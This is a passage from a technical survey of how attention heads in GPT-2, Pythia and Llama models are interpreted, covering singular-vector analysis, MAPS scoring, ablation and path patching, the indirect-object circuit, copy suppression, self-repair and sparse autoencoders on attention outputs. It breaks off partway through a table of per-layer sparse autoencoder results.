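Their estimate that 70–80% of directions are interpretable rests on systematic counts for neuron weights, not head weights, so it is easy to misapply to heads. They labelled 960 directions in GPT-2 medium by hand, 40 for each block of neurons, and accepted a direction if roughly 70–80% of its top tokens fitted one theme. They then had GPT-3 label the first 30 directions of each block in GPT-2 small, medium and large, and used a second prompt to check each label. The accepted share rose from about 40–50% in early layers to 80–90% in later ones. For OV circuits they gave only examples, because taking 50 directions for every head in GPT-2 medium would have produced 19,200 token lists. They had no success with QK circuits.

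The results also depended on who labelled the directions. As the singular values got smaller, the share of directions judged interpretable rose and then fell in the hand labels, but stayed about the same in GPT-3's. GPT-3 tended to invent themes for lists that had none, and its answers changed with the number of themed examples in the prompt. The exact percentages therefore probably depend as much on the labeller as on the model being studied.

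As a baseline, Millidge and Black decomposed matrices of random numbers and found no themes. The themes therefore do not come from the vocabulary alone. But this baseline cannot show that singular vectors are better than other directions in the same head's output space. Testing that would require randomly mixing the head's own directions and judging the resulting lists too.

The researchers also tested a few directions by removing them from the weights. After a prompt that called for "fire", removing the fire direction lowered the probability of that word more than removing other directions did, while removing a direction for ice raised it. These edits rarely changed the model's overall behaviour, and the researchers suspected that many other parts of the model do similar processing.

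### MAPS

Elhelo and Geva score heads directly from the OV table, using a method called MAPS. They start from a relation, such as country to capital, and a list of token pairs that express it. A head's score for the relation is

φ = (number of pairs (s, t) where t is among the top k tokens for s) / (number of pairs)

If a head puts the right capital among its top ten tokens for 9 of 20 countries, its score is 0.45. They checked the top ten tokens (k = 10) for most relations in GPT-2, but only the top token (k = 1) for copying, where the head has to rank the token itself first. They counted a head as implementing a relation if its score was at least 0.15, a threshold they chose partly by comparing trained heads with randomly initialised ones. To find heads that suppress a token, they reversed the signs in the table.

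They tested 20 relations in six models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, including GPT-2 xl, the largest GPT-2. They checked whether the scores match what heads write on real prompts such as "This is a document about England". In Llama-3.1 8B, the correlation was 0.95 for copying names and 0.85 for country to capital, but much lower for some relations. For a word's last letter, it fell from 0.67 to 0.36 when the head could attend to the rest of the prompt. A head may therefore behave differently in context than its table suggests.

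They then removed the highest-scoring heads for a relation, up to 150 of them, and measured how often the model still answered correctly. The control tasks used other relations. In Pythia 12B, some of the results were:

| Relation | Accuracy before | Relation heads removed | Random heads removed | Control tasks, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.89, 0.90 |
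| Adjective to comparative | 0.91 | 0.20 | 0.82 | 0.92, 0.63 |
| Word to first letter | 0.91 | 0.34 | 0.87 | 0.91, 0.74 |
| Copying | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.95, 0.88 |

The comparison with random heads is good evidence that the scores identify heads that matter. The heads for comparatives are less specific, since removing them also hurt performance on the control tasks.

MAPS also recovered the known heads in GPT-2 small that copy names or suppress them, and found 25 more heads with similar scores that earlier studies had not recognised. Elhelo and Geva suggest that these may take part in related tasks, but they are better regarded as candidates until someone tests this.

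MAPS can also run without a list of relations. It selects the 30 tokens whose vectors a head's OV matrix stretches most relative to their original length, collects the five tokens that each maps to most strongly, and asks GPT-4o to describe any pattern. Without dividing by the original length, tokens with long vectors would dominate. In GPT-2 xl, the mappings selected this way barely overlapped with the largest entries in the table, averaging 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two reasonable ways to choose a head's top tokens can therefore lead to quite different descriptions.

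GPT-4o described a pattern for 62% of the 2,224 heads in GPT-2 xl and Pythia 6.9B. The share was 60–96% in the middle and upper layers but 20–60% in the early and last ones. One head mapped a unit of time to a longer one, such as day to month, month to year and year to decade. Another completed word fragments, such as "inhib" to "inhibition". The 62% is approximate, because human judges agreed with GPT-4o only 80% of the time on whether a head had a pattern.

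### Breaking up the scores on real prompts

The singular vectors of QK circuits are hard to put into words, but they can still show which parts of the input a head uses. Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, split each attention score in GPT-2 small into 64 terms, one for each pair of singular vectors. Unlike the searches above, this requires running the model. They used 256 unfinished sentences that the model should complete with a name. For example, if Mary and John go shopping and John then hands a drink to someone, the model should fill in "Mary".

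To separate the important terms from the rest, they discarded the largest set of terms that added up to zero or less. For example, if the terms are 12, 6, 3, 1, −2 and −3, the last four sum to −1, so only 12 and 6 remain. In GPT-2 small, when a head gave more than half its attention to one token, typically 20 or fewer of the 64 terms remained, and often only two or three. The number was also small for general text from a large public dataset.

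The number of remaining terms depended on what the head does. L4H11, the previous-token head, mainly used one. L8H6, which in these sentences helps the model avoid repeating "John", consistently used about six. L3H0, which detects duplicate tokens, used many, as expected for a head that must compare whole token identities. In L9H9, which copies names, the strength of the key-side directions cleanly separated names from other words. This is evidence for at least one interpretable feature in a QK circuit, although the examples all came from one kind of sentence.

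Franco and Crovella then traced which earlier heads had written along the important directions. Removing these small contributions usually made the model worse at choosing the right name, and strengthening them made it better. As a control, they changed the same number of singular directions, chosen at random from those the head was not using. When they kept only the most frequent connections, 52% of the heads in the trace belonged to the circuit that earlier work had found for this task, and the trace included 69% of that circuit's heads.

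The rule for discarding terms might produce a short list from almost any set of 64 numbers. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, addressed this concern with a better control. They measured how unequal the 64 contributions were in a set of heads over the course of training, using Pythia-160M, a small model with public copies from many stages of training. A few contributions came to dominate as training went on. When they randomly rotated the singular vectors but kept the singular values, this effect disappeared. In the trained model, one to four terms were typically enough to account for the attention.

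They also explained why singular vectors might match features. In a toy model that stored 20 features in ten dimensions, they trained a head to attend when one feature was present at the query position and another at the key position. After training, the strongest pair of singular vectors pointed along those two features. They proved that the query-side singular vector in this case is proportional to Σ⁻¹x, where x is the feature and Σ is a matrix that describes how all the features are spread out. The singular vector therefore points along the feature if the features are spread evenly. When the researchers made the spread as uneven as they estimated it to be in GPT-2, the average cosine similarity between singular vector and feature was still above 0.75. But they did not identify individual features in GPT-2 or Pythia, so the evidence for real heads is indirect.

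Later work tries to describe these directions in words. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) refines the tracing method and reports that the resulting signals can often be described briefly in plain language. In *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026) had a language model describe the top three singular vectors of every head in Llama 3.2-1B, using text that activated them. One pair of singular vectors in head L11H25 concerned festivals and seasonal events, and the head attended from "pumpkin" to "Halloween". Setting that pair's singular value to zero weakened this attention. The descriptions of many other vectors scored zero when tested on text.

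### Real features that the weights hide

A head's singular vectors must be at right angles to each other, even when its features are not. Suppose a matrix reads two equally important features, (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.87), which are 60 degrees apart, and writes each back unchanged. The matrix is the sum of these two parts, and its singular values are 1.5 and 0.5. Its first singular vector, (0.87, 0.5), lies halfway between the features, and its second, (−0.5, 0.87), points along the difference between them. The word list for the first would mix two themes, and neither list would isolate a feature, even though the head has only two features and enough dimensions to represent both.

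SVD also finds at most 64 directions on each side of a matrix, so it cannot give every feature its own direction if a head uses more than 64 features. In the toy model, Franco and colleagues found that some features share singular vectors in this case, though most vectors still align with a feature.

Looking only at the strongest directions can also miss ones that matter. In Pythia, the largest contributions to attention often came from the smallest singular values, because the input can have a large component along a direction that the matrix barely amplifies. *Small Singular Values Matter* (2024) compares the weights of BERT, Pythia and Llama-8B with the predictions of random matrix theory, and also argues against discarding the smallest singular values.

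Other features have no good translation into tokens. L4H11 attends to the previous position whatever the words are, and no list of words can express that. Middle-layer heads also read what earlier heads and neurons have written. The Claude Haiku 3.5 head that attended to "a" responded to information about Zambia at that position, which the embedding of "a" does not contain. Similarly, an induction head's keys depend on the previous token, which an earlier head has copied into the stream. The QK table above includes only the token's own embedding, so it would miss the match.

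Even where a feature does concern tokens, the projection is only approximate. The first block of neurons adds its output to the stream before later heads read it, so some researchers pass the embeddings through that block before applying the head. One study used this method to find successor heads, which map an item such as "Monday" to the next in its series. Layer normalization, which the model applies before the head and again before the unembedding, adds to the error because its scale depends on everything else in the stream. MAPS also leaves out the bias terms, which would be a serious omission in a QK table for GPT-2, because the model's query bias helps produce the attention sink on the first token.

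### False features in the word lists

People and language models can easily find a theme in a short list of tokens. Words with related meanings tend to have similar vectors, so if one word scores highly along a direction, related words often do too. The theme may then reflect how the word vectors are arranged, even if the head does not use it as a single feature. The BERT study in the previous section found the same problem with sentences.

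Automatic scoring does not remove the problem. Cho and colleagues point out that language models can also write plausible, high-scoring descriptions of random features, so they don't treat high scores as proof that their singular vectors are meaningful. They rely instead on the vectors' role in the head's computation and on experiments such as the one with "pumpkin".

A head's weights also show what it would do with an input, but not whether it ever receives that input. For example, an OV circuit can map "France" to "Paris" in a head whose QK circuit never attends to country names. Or later components may cancel what the head writes. To find out whether the model uses the mapping, researchers have to run the model on text and change the head's output.

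## Switching heads off and replacing their outputs

The simplest way to change a head's output is to remove it. Many of these experiments use unfinished sentences like "John and Mary went to the store, John gave a bottle of milk to". The next word should be "Mary", the indirect object, rather than "John", the subject. Researchers usually measure success by the logit difference, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". A difference of 3 makes "Mary" about 20 times as probable as "John" (e³ ≈ 20).

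### Five methods and the questions they answer

Zero ablation sets a head's output to zero to test how the model behaves without that head. But zero is an arbitrary value. If a head writes roughly the same vector on every text, later components may depend on that vector, and removing it can worsen the model's predictions for reasons unrelated to the sentence. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found that zero ablation gave noisy results in GPT-2 small.

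Mean ablation replaces a head's output with its average over a set of reference texts. This keeps whatever those texts have in common, so it measures how much the model depends on the information that varies between them. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with the same structure but three unrelated names, such as "John and Mary went to the store, Anna gave a bottle of milk to". If every reference sentence had repeated a name, the average would have kept the information that a name was repeated, which the model depends on for this task.

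Activation patching replaces a head's output with its output on a single other text. We run the model on the altered sentence with Anna, record the head's output, insert it into a run on the original sentence, and let all later components recompute. If the logit difference falls, the head was carrying information that differs between the two sentences and affects the answer. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, distinguish inserting an output from the altered sentence into the original run, which tests whether a component is necessary, from the reverse, which tests whether it is sufficient.

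Path patching measures the effect of one head along a particular route, such as the effect of L8H6 on the logit difference through the query of L9H9. We first run the model on both sentences and save the head outputs. We then run it on the original again, giving L8H6 its output from the other sentence and holding every other head at its original output. During this run, we record the query that L9H9 would compute. Finally, we run the model on the original once more, replacing only that query, and measure the logit difference.

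Direct logit attribution measures how much a head itself adds to each logit, without changing the model. It takes the dot product of the head's output with the unembedding vectors of "Mary" and "John". If the results are 2.0 and 0.5, the head directly contributes 1.5 to the logit difference (ignoring the final layer normalization). The method leaves out the head's effects through later components, so it works best for heads in the last few layers.

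### The indirect-object circuit

GPT-2 small is good at this task. On 100,000 generated sentences, Wang and colleagues found that the model preferred the correct name to the other name 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7%, possibly because it used different sentences or a stricter test, such as requiring the correct name to be the most probable of all words.

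Wang and colleagues looked for the circuit behind this behaviour, meaning a set of components that together perform the task. They found 26 heads and sorted them into seven classes. The last column gives the circuit's logit difference after they removed each whole class, compared with about 3.10 for the intact circuit.

| Class | Heads | Role in the example sentence | Logit difference without the class |
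|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | L2H2, L4H11 | Copy information about the first "John" to the next token, "and" | 1.31 |
| Duplicate-token heads | L0H1, L0H10, L3H0 | Attend from the second "John" to the first | 0.60 |
| Induction heads | L5H5, L5H8, L5H9, L6H9 | Attend from the second "John" to "and" | 0.97 |
| S-inhibition heads (S for subject) | L7H3, L7H9, L8H6, L8H10 | Attend from the final "to" to the second "John", and turn the name movers away from "John" | 0.24 |
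| Name movers | L9H6, L9H9, L10H0 | Attend from the final "to" to "Mary" and raise its logit | 2.11 |
| Negative name movers | L10H7, L11H10 | Attend to "Mary" and lower its logit | 4.07 |
| Backup name movers | L9H0, L9H7, L10H1, L10H2, L10H6, L10H10, L11H2, L11H9 | Mostly copy names if the name movers are missing | – |

The researchers worked backwards from the prediction, using path patching from each head directly to the logits to find the three name movers, whose removal lowered the logit difference, and the two negative name movers, whose removal raised it. The name movers gave "Mary" an average attention weight of 0.59. To check that these heads copy names in general, the researchers passed the vectors of many names through each head's OV circuit. The name was among the five most likely tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

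The researchers next investigated why the name movers attend to "Mary" and not to "John". They found the four S-inhibition heads by path patching into the name movers' queries. When they replaced what these heads send to the queries, the name movers attended more to the first "John". They then patched into the values of the S-inhibition heads and found the duplicate-token and induction heads, which mainly pass on the position of the first "John" rather than the name itself. Path patching into the keys of the induction heads identified the previous-token heads.

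Some of these descriptions also held outside the task. On repeated random tokens, L4H11 and L2H2 had the highest previous-token scores of all heads, and L5H5 and L6H9 again scored high for induction. But L0H10 did not behave like a duplicate-token head on the random tokens. In ordinary text, it attended strongly to the current token, and attended to an earlier occurrence when the current token was a repeated name.

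### How well the circuit held up

Wang and colleagues tested the circuit in three ways, including for faithfulness and minimality. A circuit is faithful if it performs about as well as the whole model when everything else is ablated. Theirs kept 87% of the logit difference when all other heads were mean-ablated. A circuit is minimal if every head in it matters. In theirs, each head changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value in some combination of heads.

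Completeness is harder to establish. If a circuit is complete, it should behave like the whole model when the same heads are removed from both, whichever of the circuit's heads those are. The circuit passed this test for random sets of heads and for whole classes. But a search for the most damaging sets found some for which the circuit and the model differed by up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several classes, and nobody could identify what the circuit was missing.

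Faithfulness alone is a weak test of the circuit, because a smaller version with only 13 of the 26 heads, and no backup or negative heads, was about as faithful. The circuit also leaves out the neurons. Ablating any single block of neurons except the first had little effect, but ablating all the blocks after the first reduced the logit difference to −1.1, so the wrong name had the higher logit.

The circuit did help predict a mistake. If the model finds the answer by avoiding the repeated name, repeating the other name too should cause errors. When a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" was added to the middle of the prompt, the average logit difference fell to 1.23 and the model ranked the wrong name higher 23% of the time. When the added sentence repeated the subject's name instead, the model made this error only 0.4% of the time. The researchers noted that someone could have found these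 examples without knowing the circuit.

Surprisingly, the negative name movers attend to the correct name, as the name movers do, but lower its logit. Wang and colleagues speculated that this might help the model hedge against confident mistakes, but had no evidence for this.

### L10H7 and copy suppression

In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) explained L10H7 by studying it on ordinary text instead of one task. In "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict "love" because it has just occurred. At "and", L10H7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. They hypothesized that the head's main role is to attend to and suppress tokens that earlier components predict and that are already in the text.

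This explains why L10H7 suppresses "Mary" in the indirect-object task even though it is the correct answer. The name movers predict "Mary", which is already in the text. To test this, the researchers replaced the outputs that the two negative heads, L10H7 and L11H10, received from the name movers with outputs from sentences about unrelated people. Both negative heads then attended almost equally to the two names.

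They tested the hypothesis on ordinary text from OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training data. They sampled from the 5% of positions where L10H7 had the greatest effect, which accounted for half of its total benefit to the model's predictions. An example counted as copy suppression if a token from the text was already among the model's ten most likely predictions, was one of the two tokens that L10H7 attended to most, and was among the ten tokens whose logits it lowered most. In the sample, 80% met all three conditions.

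#### Evidence from the weights

The OV table in the previous section starts from each token's own vector, but McDougall and colleagues passed these vectors through the first block of neurons before applying the head. If L10H7 suppresses whatever it attends to, the diagonal entries of the resulting table, which show each token's effect on its own logit, should be very negative. For 84.7% of the tokens in the vocabulary, the token itself was among the ten that the head suppressed most when attending to it. Many of the exceptions were function words such as "of" and "the".

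The result also held on real text. When L10H7 attended from one position to another with a weight above 0.1, the attended token was among the ten most suppressed tokens 78% of the time. It was often not the most suppressed, but in 90% of those cases the most suppressed token was closely related to it, such as "prison" when the head attended to "prisons". The researchers therefore suggested that the head suppresses a word along with its variants.

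Testing the QK circuit required a query that represents a prediction rather than the current token. The query used was the predicted token's unembedding vector, the direction the model writes along to predict that token. For 95.7% of the vocabulary, the query for a token gave its highest score to that same token. This could mean only that L10H7 looks for similar vectors, since GPT-2 uses the same numbers for embedding and unembedding. To check this, the calculation was repeated with the current token's vector as the query, and the match was much weaker.

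#### What the 76.9% measures

The best-known result about L10H7 is that copy suppression explains 76.9% of what it does. To get this number, McDougall and colleagues removed the parts of the head's output that copy suppression does not cover. At each position, they kept only the contributions from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and replaced the others with their averages. They then reduced each remaining contribution to the part that lowers the logit of the attended token.

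They then compared the model's predictions with and without this change, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. If p is the model's normal distribution over the next token and q the distribution after an ablation,

D(p‖q) = Σₜ pₜ log(pₜ / qₜ), with t running over the vocabulary

effect explained = 1 − D(restricted head) / D(mean-ablated head)

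Both divergences are averages over OpenWebText. For example, if ablating the head's direct effect gave an average divergence of 0.100 and restricting it to copy suppression gave 0.023, the hypothesis would explain 77% of the effect. The hypothesis explained 88% of the effect in the 1% of cases where the head mattered most.

The 76.9% figure is a share of the head's direct effect on the model's predictions, not the share of tokens on which the head performs copy suppression. It also depends on the measure. The share was 82% for the average change in the model's loss (its prediction error on the actual next token), but only 45% when increases and decreases in loss could not cancel out.

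The test also provides little evidence about when the head acts, because the restricted head kept its original attention weights and the hypothesis did not have to predict them. When the researchers recomputed the attention using only the direction of each predicted token, they recovered just 25% of the effect. Allowing for related words and fitting two extra numbers for every token in the vocabulary raised this to 61%. Similar restrictions also preserved more than half of the effect for many other heads in layers 9 to 11, although L10H7 scored highest.

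Despite these caveats, this is one of the best-tested descriptions of a head in GPT-2 small, because it makes specific predictions about the head's weights and its behavior on ordinary text, and most of them hold. It is still unclear why such heads form. L10H7 reduces the model's overconfidence, while most other heads increase it, but McDougall and colleagues caution that this may be a side effect.

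### Successor heads

A description of a head can also apply across models, as it does for successor heads, which turn "Monday" into "Tuesday". In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) collected tokens from eight series, including numbers, days, months and letters, and passed each through the first block of neurons, a head's OV circuit and the unembedding. They counted a token as a success if its successor received a higher logit than any other item in the series, and they classed a head as a successor head if it succeeded on more than half of the tokens.

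They found such heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters. The heads also helped the models predict real text, such as the next number in a numbered list.

Gould and colleagues then examined the input to one of these successor heads, L12H0 in Pythia-1.4B. Using a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a vector as a sum of a few learned directions, they found directions that numbers with the same last digit tend to share. A linear classifier trained to identify a number's last digit also worked on other series, where it gave the right position (modulo 10) for 94 of 102 tokens. This suggests that the head does not store a separate rule for each series. But they also found that successor heads perform other tasks, so even this clear description of a head is incomplete.

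### Self-repair

Ablation can badly underestimate a head's role, because later components may compensate for its loss. Wang and colleagues saw this when they ablated all three name movers in GPT-2 small at once. The logit difference fell by only 5%, although these heads had the largest positive direct effects. It fell much further, from 3.10 to 2.11, when they ablated the same heads in the isolated circuit, perhaps because other heads in the full model also helped compensate.

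After the ablation, other heads took over the copying. The researchers chose the eight with the largest direct effects that did not belong to another class and called them backup name movers. In the intact model, only four behaved much like name movers. Two copied both names about equally, one mostly copied the first "John", and one followed the subject of the clause.

The effect of ablating a head is therefore roughly

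change in logit difference ≈ −(direct effect) + self-repair

If a head directly contributes 1.5 to the logit difference and later components compensate for 1.3 of that when the head is ablated, the logit difference falls by only 0.2. A researcher who looked only at the ablation would conclude that the head hardly matters. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) uses this relation and reports that self-repair for L9H9 grew as a model was trained more on indirect-object sentences.

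#### How later components compensate

Some of the compensation comes from the negative heads. When the name movers stop predicting "Mary", L10H7 and L11H10 have less to suppress, and the logit difference rises. McDougall and colleagues measured how much each later head's direct contribution increased when they ablated the name movers, and divided that by the total increase over all these heads. The two negative heads accounted for 39% of the self-repair.

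In the intact model, the name movers' outputs make the backup heads attend less to "Mary". Without the name movers, the backup heads attend to it more and copy it. McDougall and colleagues could partly explain the negative heads by the direction that predicts "Mary", but removing that direction made little difference to most backup heads. Something else in the name movers' output must control those heads, and they did not identify it.

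The negative heads also compensate for each other. In Wang and colleagues' circuit, removing L10H7 alone raised the logit difference from 3.10 to 3.27, and removing L11H10 alone raised it to 3.13. Removing both raised it to 4.07, though ablating them only separately would have suggested that neither has much effect.

Neurons also contribute to self-repair. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, describe later neurons that partly cancel an earlier component's output. If a head adds 1 to a logit and these neurons subtract 0.7 in response, ablating the head removes both effects, so the logit falls by only 0.3. They found that the final layer normalization contributes as well, since removing a component changes the scale of everything else in the residual stream.

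#### Measuring self-repair in 2026

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured the same effect in GPT-2 small with their own sentences. Ablating the three name movers changed a logit difference of 2.57 by only 0.28, or about 11%. When they also ablated the eight backup heads, the damage was 1.9 times the sum of the heads' separate effects.

They also tested a way to find backup heads without knowing them in advance. They measured the effect of ablating each remaining head, first in the intact model and then after ablating the name movers, and ranked the heads by how much this effect grew. A randomly chosen backup head ranked above a randomly chosen non-backup head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. The 94% fell to 40% when they replaced the name movers with other sets of three heads whose ablation did similar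 damage, so the backups respond specifically to the loss of the name movers.

The list of backups came from the original study, which had chosen them by a similar kind of ablation, so this is not fully independent evidence that the list is right. But the result does imply that a search that ablates heads one at a time can miss a head that matters only when another is absent.

Gong and colleagues describe the backups as dormant until the name movers fail. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nothing needs to switch on. Instead of removing an upstream component, they varied the strength of its signal, from 1 (its normal value) through 0 (no information about the answer) to −1 (the value for the opposite answer). They found that a later component's contribution often follows a straight line:

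contribution = own + γ × strength

If γ is negative, the component counteracts the upstream signal. Suppose own is 0.8 and γ is −0.8. At normal signal strength the component contributes nothing, so it looks dormant. When the signal is removed, it contributes 0.8, even though γ has not changed.

Most of their evidence comes from true-or-false questions given to four larger models, where 68 of 81 neurons and other directions had a slope reliably different from zero. They could apply the test to ten heads in the indirect-object circuit of GPT-2 small. Seven followed the line, all with negative slopes, which supports their account for most of the heads tested. The other three did not fit, so there may still be more than one mechanism.

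### Do heads keep the same role?

Self-repair also suggests that a head's role depends on which other heads are present. Nam, Conklin and colleagues tested this in four Llama 3 models in *Causal Head Gating* (2025). They multiplied each head's output by a number between 0 and 1, called a gate, and trained all the gates together to improve the model's predictions on a task. They then continued training twice, once with slight pressure on the gates toward 1 and once with slight pressure toward 0.

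A head helps with the task if its gate stays open under pressure to close, and interferes if its gate stays closed under pressure to open. If the gate moves with the pressure in both cases, the head is irrelevant. In ablations, the three groups affected performance as expected.

But many heads changed groups when the researchers repeated the training from ten random starting points. Across all tasks, 84% of heads helped or interfered in at least one run. For questions about syntax, about 70% of heads helped in at least one run, but at most 1.5% helped in every run. Mathematics was more consistent, with 18–38% of heads helping in every run. The models' weights were the same each time, so heads probably changed groups because different sets of heads can each do the task.

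#### Consistency and specificity of circuits

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, asked whether a model uses the same components on different examples of a task, and different components for different tasks. They used automatic methods to find circuits in five newer models for six tasks, including indirect objects, arithmetic and science questions. For each example they selected the 10% of components (heads and whole blocks of neurons) with the highest estimated effects. They defined a task's circuit as the components selected for at least half of its examples.

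The circuits were consistent across a task's examples. The task's circuit covered a median of 89% of the components selected for an individual example with one method, and 78% with the other. But the circuits were not specific to their tasks. With the first method, ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by an average of only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit. With the second, the difference was 5.4 points.

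Attention heads may still have specific roles despite this result. Blocks of neurons made up a large part of many circuits, and more than 90% of those the first method found in the Gemma 2 models. Each block contains thousands of neurons that may do unrelated things. When the researchers selected individual neurons instead, the circuits became much more specific but covered only about 4% of the neurons selected for an individual example. The few heads that different tasks shared in Llama-3.2-3B had general-purpose roles, as one would expect of a head like L10H7.

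The circuits depended more on the method than on the task. On a scale from 0 (no components in common) to 1 (identical), the two methods' circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, while the first method's circuits for two different tasks averaged 0.56.

Makou and colleagues found a similar problem in five Pythia models, using a task in which the model copies a token from earlier in the text. They extracted 75 circuits using common tokens, rare tokens and mixtures of the two. The circuits for rare and common tokens looked different, but connections found with one kind of token also worked for the others. In all but the smallest model, the connections that most circuits shared were enough to achieve at least 99% of the performance. Even repeated searches with the same kind of token gave different circuits.

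To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small models to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. They confirmed by ablation that six of these models used different components for each rule, and the tests detected the difference. In the copying task, however, the search seems to have picked different parts of the same redundant mechanism. Whether a head appears in one discovered circuit is therefore weak evidence about its role, unless further experiments test what the head does.

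## Sparse autoencoders trained on attention outputs

Ablating a head removes everything it does at once, so it cannot separate one role from another. Singular vectors divide a head into smaller pieces, but there are at most 64 and they must be at right angles. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has neither restriction. It is a small network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, and researchers try to interpret each direction as a feature. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained one on the attention output of each layer in GPT-2 small and published all twelve.

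### How an SAE is trained

Let a be an activation vector. The SAE computes an activation fⱼ for each feature in its dictionary and then a reconstruction â:

f = ReLU(W_enc (a − b_dec) + b_enc)

â = b_dec + Σⱼ fⱼ dⱼ

The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero, so a feature is either off or has a positive activation. Each dⱼ is a direction of length 1, and the b's are constant vectors. Training adjusts all of these to minimise the average of

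loss = ‖a − â‖² + λ Σⱼ fⱼ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, and λ sets its strength. Without the penalty, the SAE could use thousands of features for every vector, and nobody could interpret the result.

Suppose a is (3, 4), the constants are zero, and the dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The SAE can reconstruct a exactly with activations of 3 and 4 on the first two directions, at a penalty of 7λ, or with an activation of 5 on the third, at a penalty of 5λ. The penalty therefore favours a dictionary with a separate direction for any combination that occurs often. It also means that SAEs of this kind tend to underestimate how strongly their features are active. For example, if λ is 1, reducing the activation on the third direction from 5 to 4.5 adds a reconstruction error of 0.25 but lowers the penalty by 0.5, so the loss falls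 from 5 to 4.75.

For most layers, Kissane and colleagues used a dictionary of 24,576 features, 32 times the number of dimensions. Layers 5 and 7 had twice as many features. The researchers trained each SAE on OpenWebText, which took one night on a single graphics processor. During training, they periodically reset features that almost never fired.

### One dictionary for all the heads in a layer

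Kissane and colleagues took each head's weighted average of value vectors (64 numbers, before W_O), joined the averages for all 12 heads into one vector of 768 numbers, and trained the SAE on that. They combined the heads because several may write a single feature together, and an SAE trained on one head would have access to only part of that feature.

One such feature, found in a small two-layer model, was active in questions that begin with "Which". Three heads each accounted for more than 10% of the variance in its activation, but it was still possible to describe. Together, the heads moved information from "Which" to later tokens, and the feature raised the probability of a question mark.

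Because W_O is a linear map, the researchers expected to find the same features before and after it. But W_O mixes the heads, while in the joined vector each head keeps its own 64 coordinates. Every feature direction dᵢ therefore has 12 slices, one per head, and the length of a slice indicates how strongly that head writes the feature:

share of head h in feature i = ‖dᵢₕ‖ / Σₖ ‖dᵢₖ‖, with k running over the 12 heads

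If two slices have lengths of 0.8 and 0.6 and the rest are zero, the lengths sum to 1.4, so the shares are 57% and 43%. Squared lengths would give 64% and 36%, so the exact percentages depend partly on the convention used. The shares are computed from the SAE's weights alone, so they cannot show which head was responsible on a particular text.

For that, Kissane and colleagues used direct feature attribution. Apart from a constant, a feature's activation before the ReLU is the dot product of the joined vector with a row wᵢ of the encoder matrix. This dot product is a sum over heads, and each head's part is a sum over the positions it attended to:

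wᵢ · z = Σₕ wᵢₕ · zₕ = Σₕ Σⱼ aₕⱼ (wᵢₕ · vₕⱼ)

Here zₕ is head h's weighted average, aₕⱼ is its attention to position j, and vₕⱼ is the value vector at that position. If a head gives "board" a weight of 0.7 and the value vector has a dot product of 4 with the head's slice of the encoder row, that position contributes 0.7 × 4 = 2.8. The method treats the attention weights as fixed, so it can show that the information came from "board" but not why the head attended to it.

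#### Testing one feature closely

In the same two-layer model, Kissane and colleagues examined a feature they called "'board' is next by induction", which fires when the current token appeared earlier in the text, followed by "board". They wrote a simple rule for this pattern and compared it with the feature on ordinary text. The rule usually applied when the feature fired strongly, but there were many false positives when it fired weakly, some of them loose forms of the pattern that the rule had missed. In a million tokens, they found 68 cases where the rule applied but the feature did not fire, often because a stronger repetition in the text predicted a different token.

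The feature might instead have fired whenever "board" was likely, for any reason. To check, they wrote a sentence about a student running her fingernails down a chalkboard and stopped it after "chalk". The model confidently predicted "board", but the feature stayed off. When "chalkboard" also appeared earlier in the sentence, the feature fired. Ablating the feature increased the model's loss, and 82% of the increase came from places where "board" was the next token.

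One induction head, L1H6 in that model, accounted for 94% of the variance in the feature's activation. The researchers collected all 586 features in which this head had a share of at least 0.6. Of these, 450 passed an automatic test for induction, compared with 3 of 500 features in which the head had a share below 0.1. So an induction head that looks like one simple rule corresponded to hundreds of features, mostly one per predicted token. If GPT-2 has such features for much of its 50,000-token vocabulary, a dictionary of 24,576 features is too small to contain them all.

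### Results for GPT-2 small

Kissane and colleagues report three numbers for each layer. One is the average number of features active at a token. Another is the loss recovered, which measures how well the model predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the layer's attention output:

loss recovered = 1 − (L_SAE − L) / (L_zero − L)

L is the model's normal loss, L_SAE its loss with the reconstruction, and L_zero its loss when the attention output is zero. If these losses are 3.0, 3.1 and 3.5, the SAE recovers 80%. The remaining number is the share of features the researchers found interpretable, with its 95% confidence interval.

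| Layer | Active features per token | Loss recovered | Interpretable features | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 99% | 97% | 82–100% |
| 1 | 20 | 78% | 87% | 69–96% |
| 2 | 16 | 90% | 97% | 83–100% |
| 3 | 15 | 84% | 77% | 58–90% |
| 4 | 15 | 88% | 97% | 83–100% |
| 5 | 20 | 85% | 80% | 61–92% |
| 6 | 19 | 82% | 77% | 58–90% |
| 7 | 19 | 83% | 70% | 51–85% |
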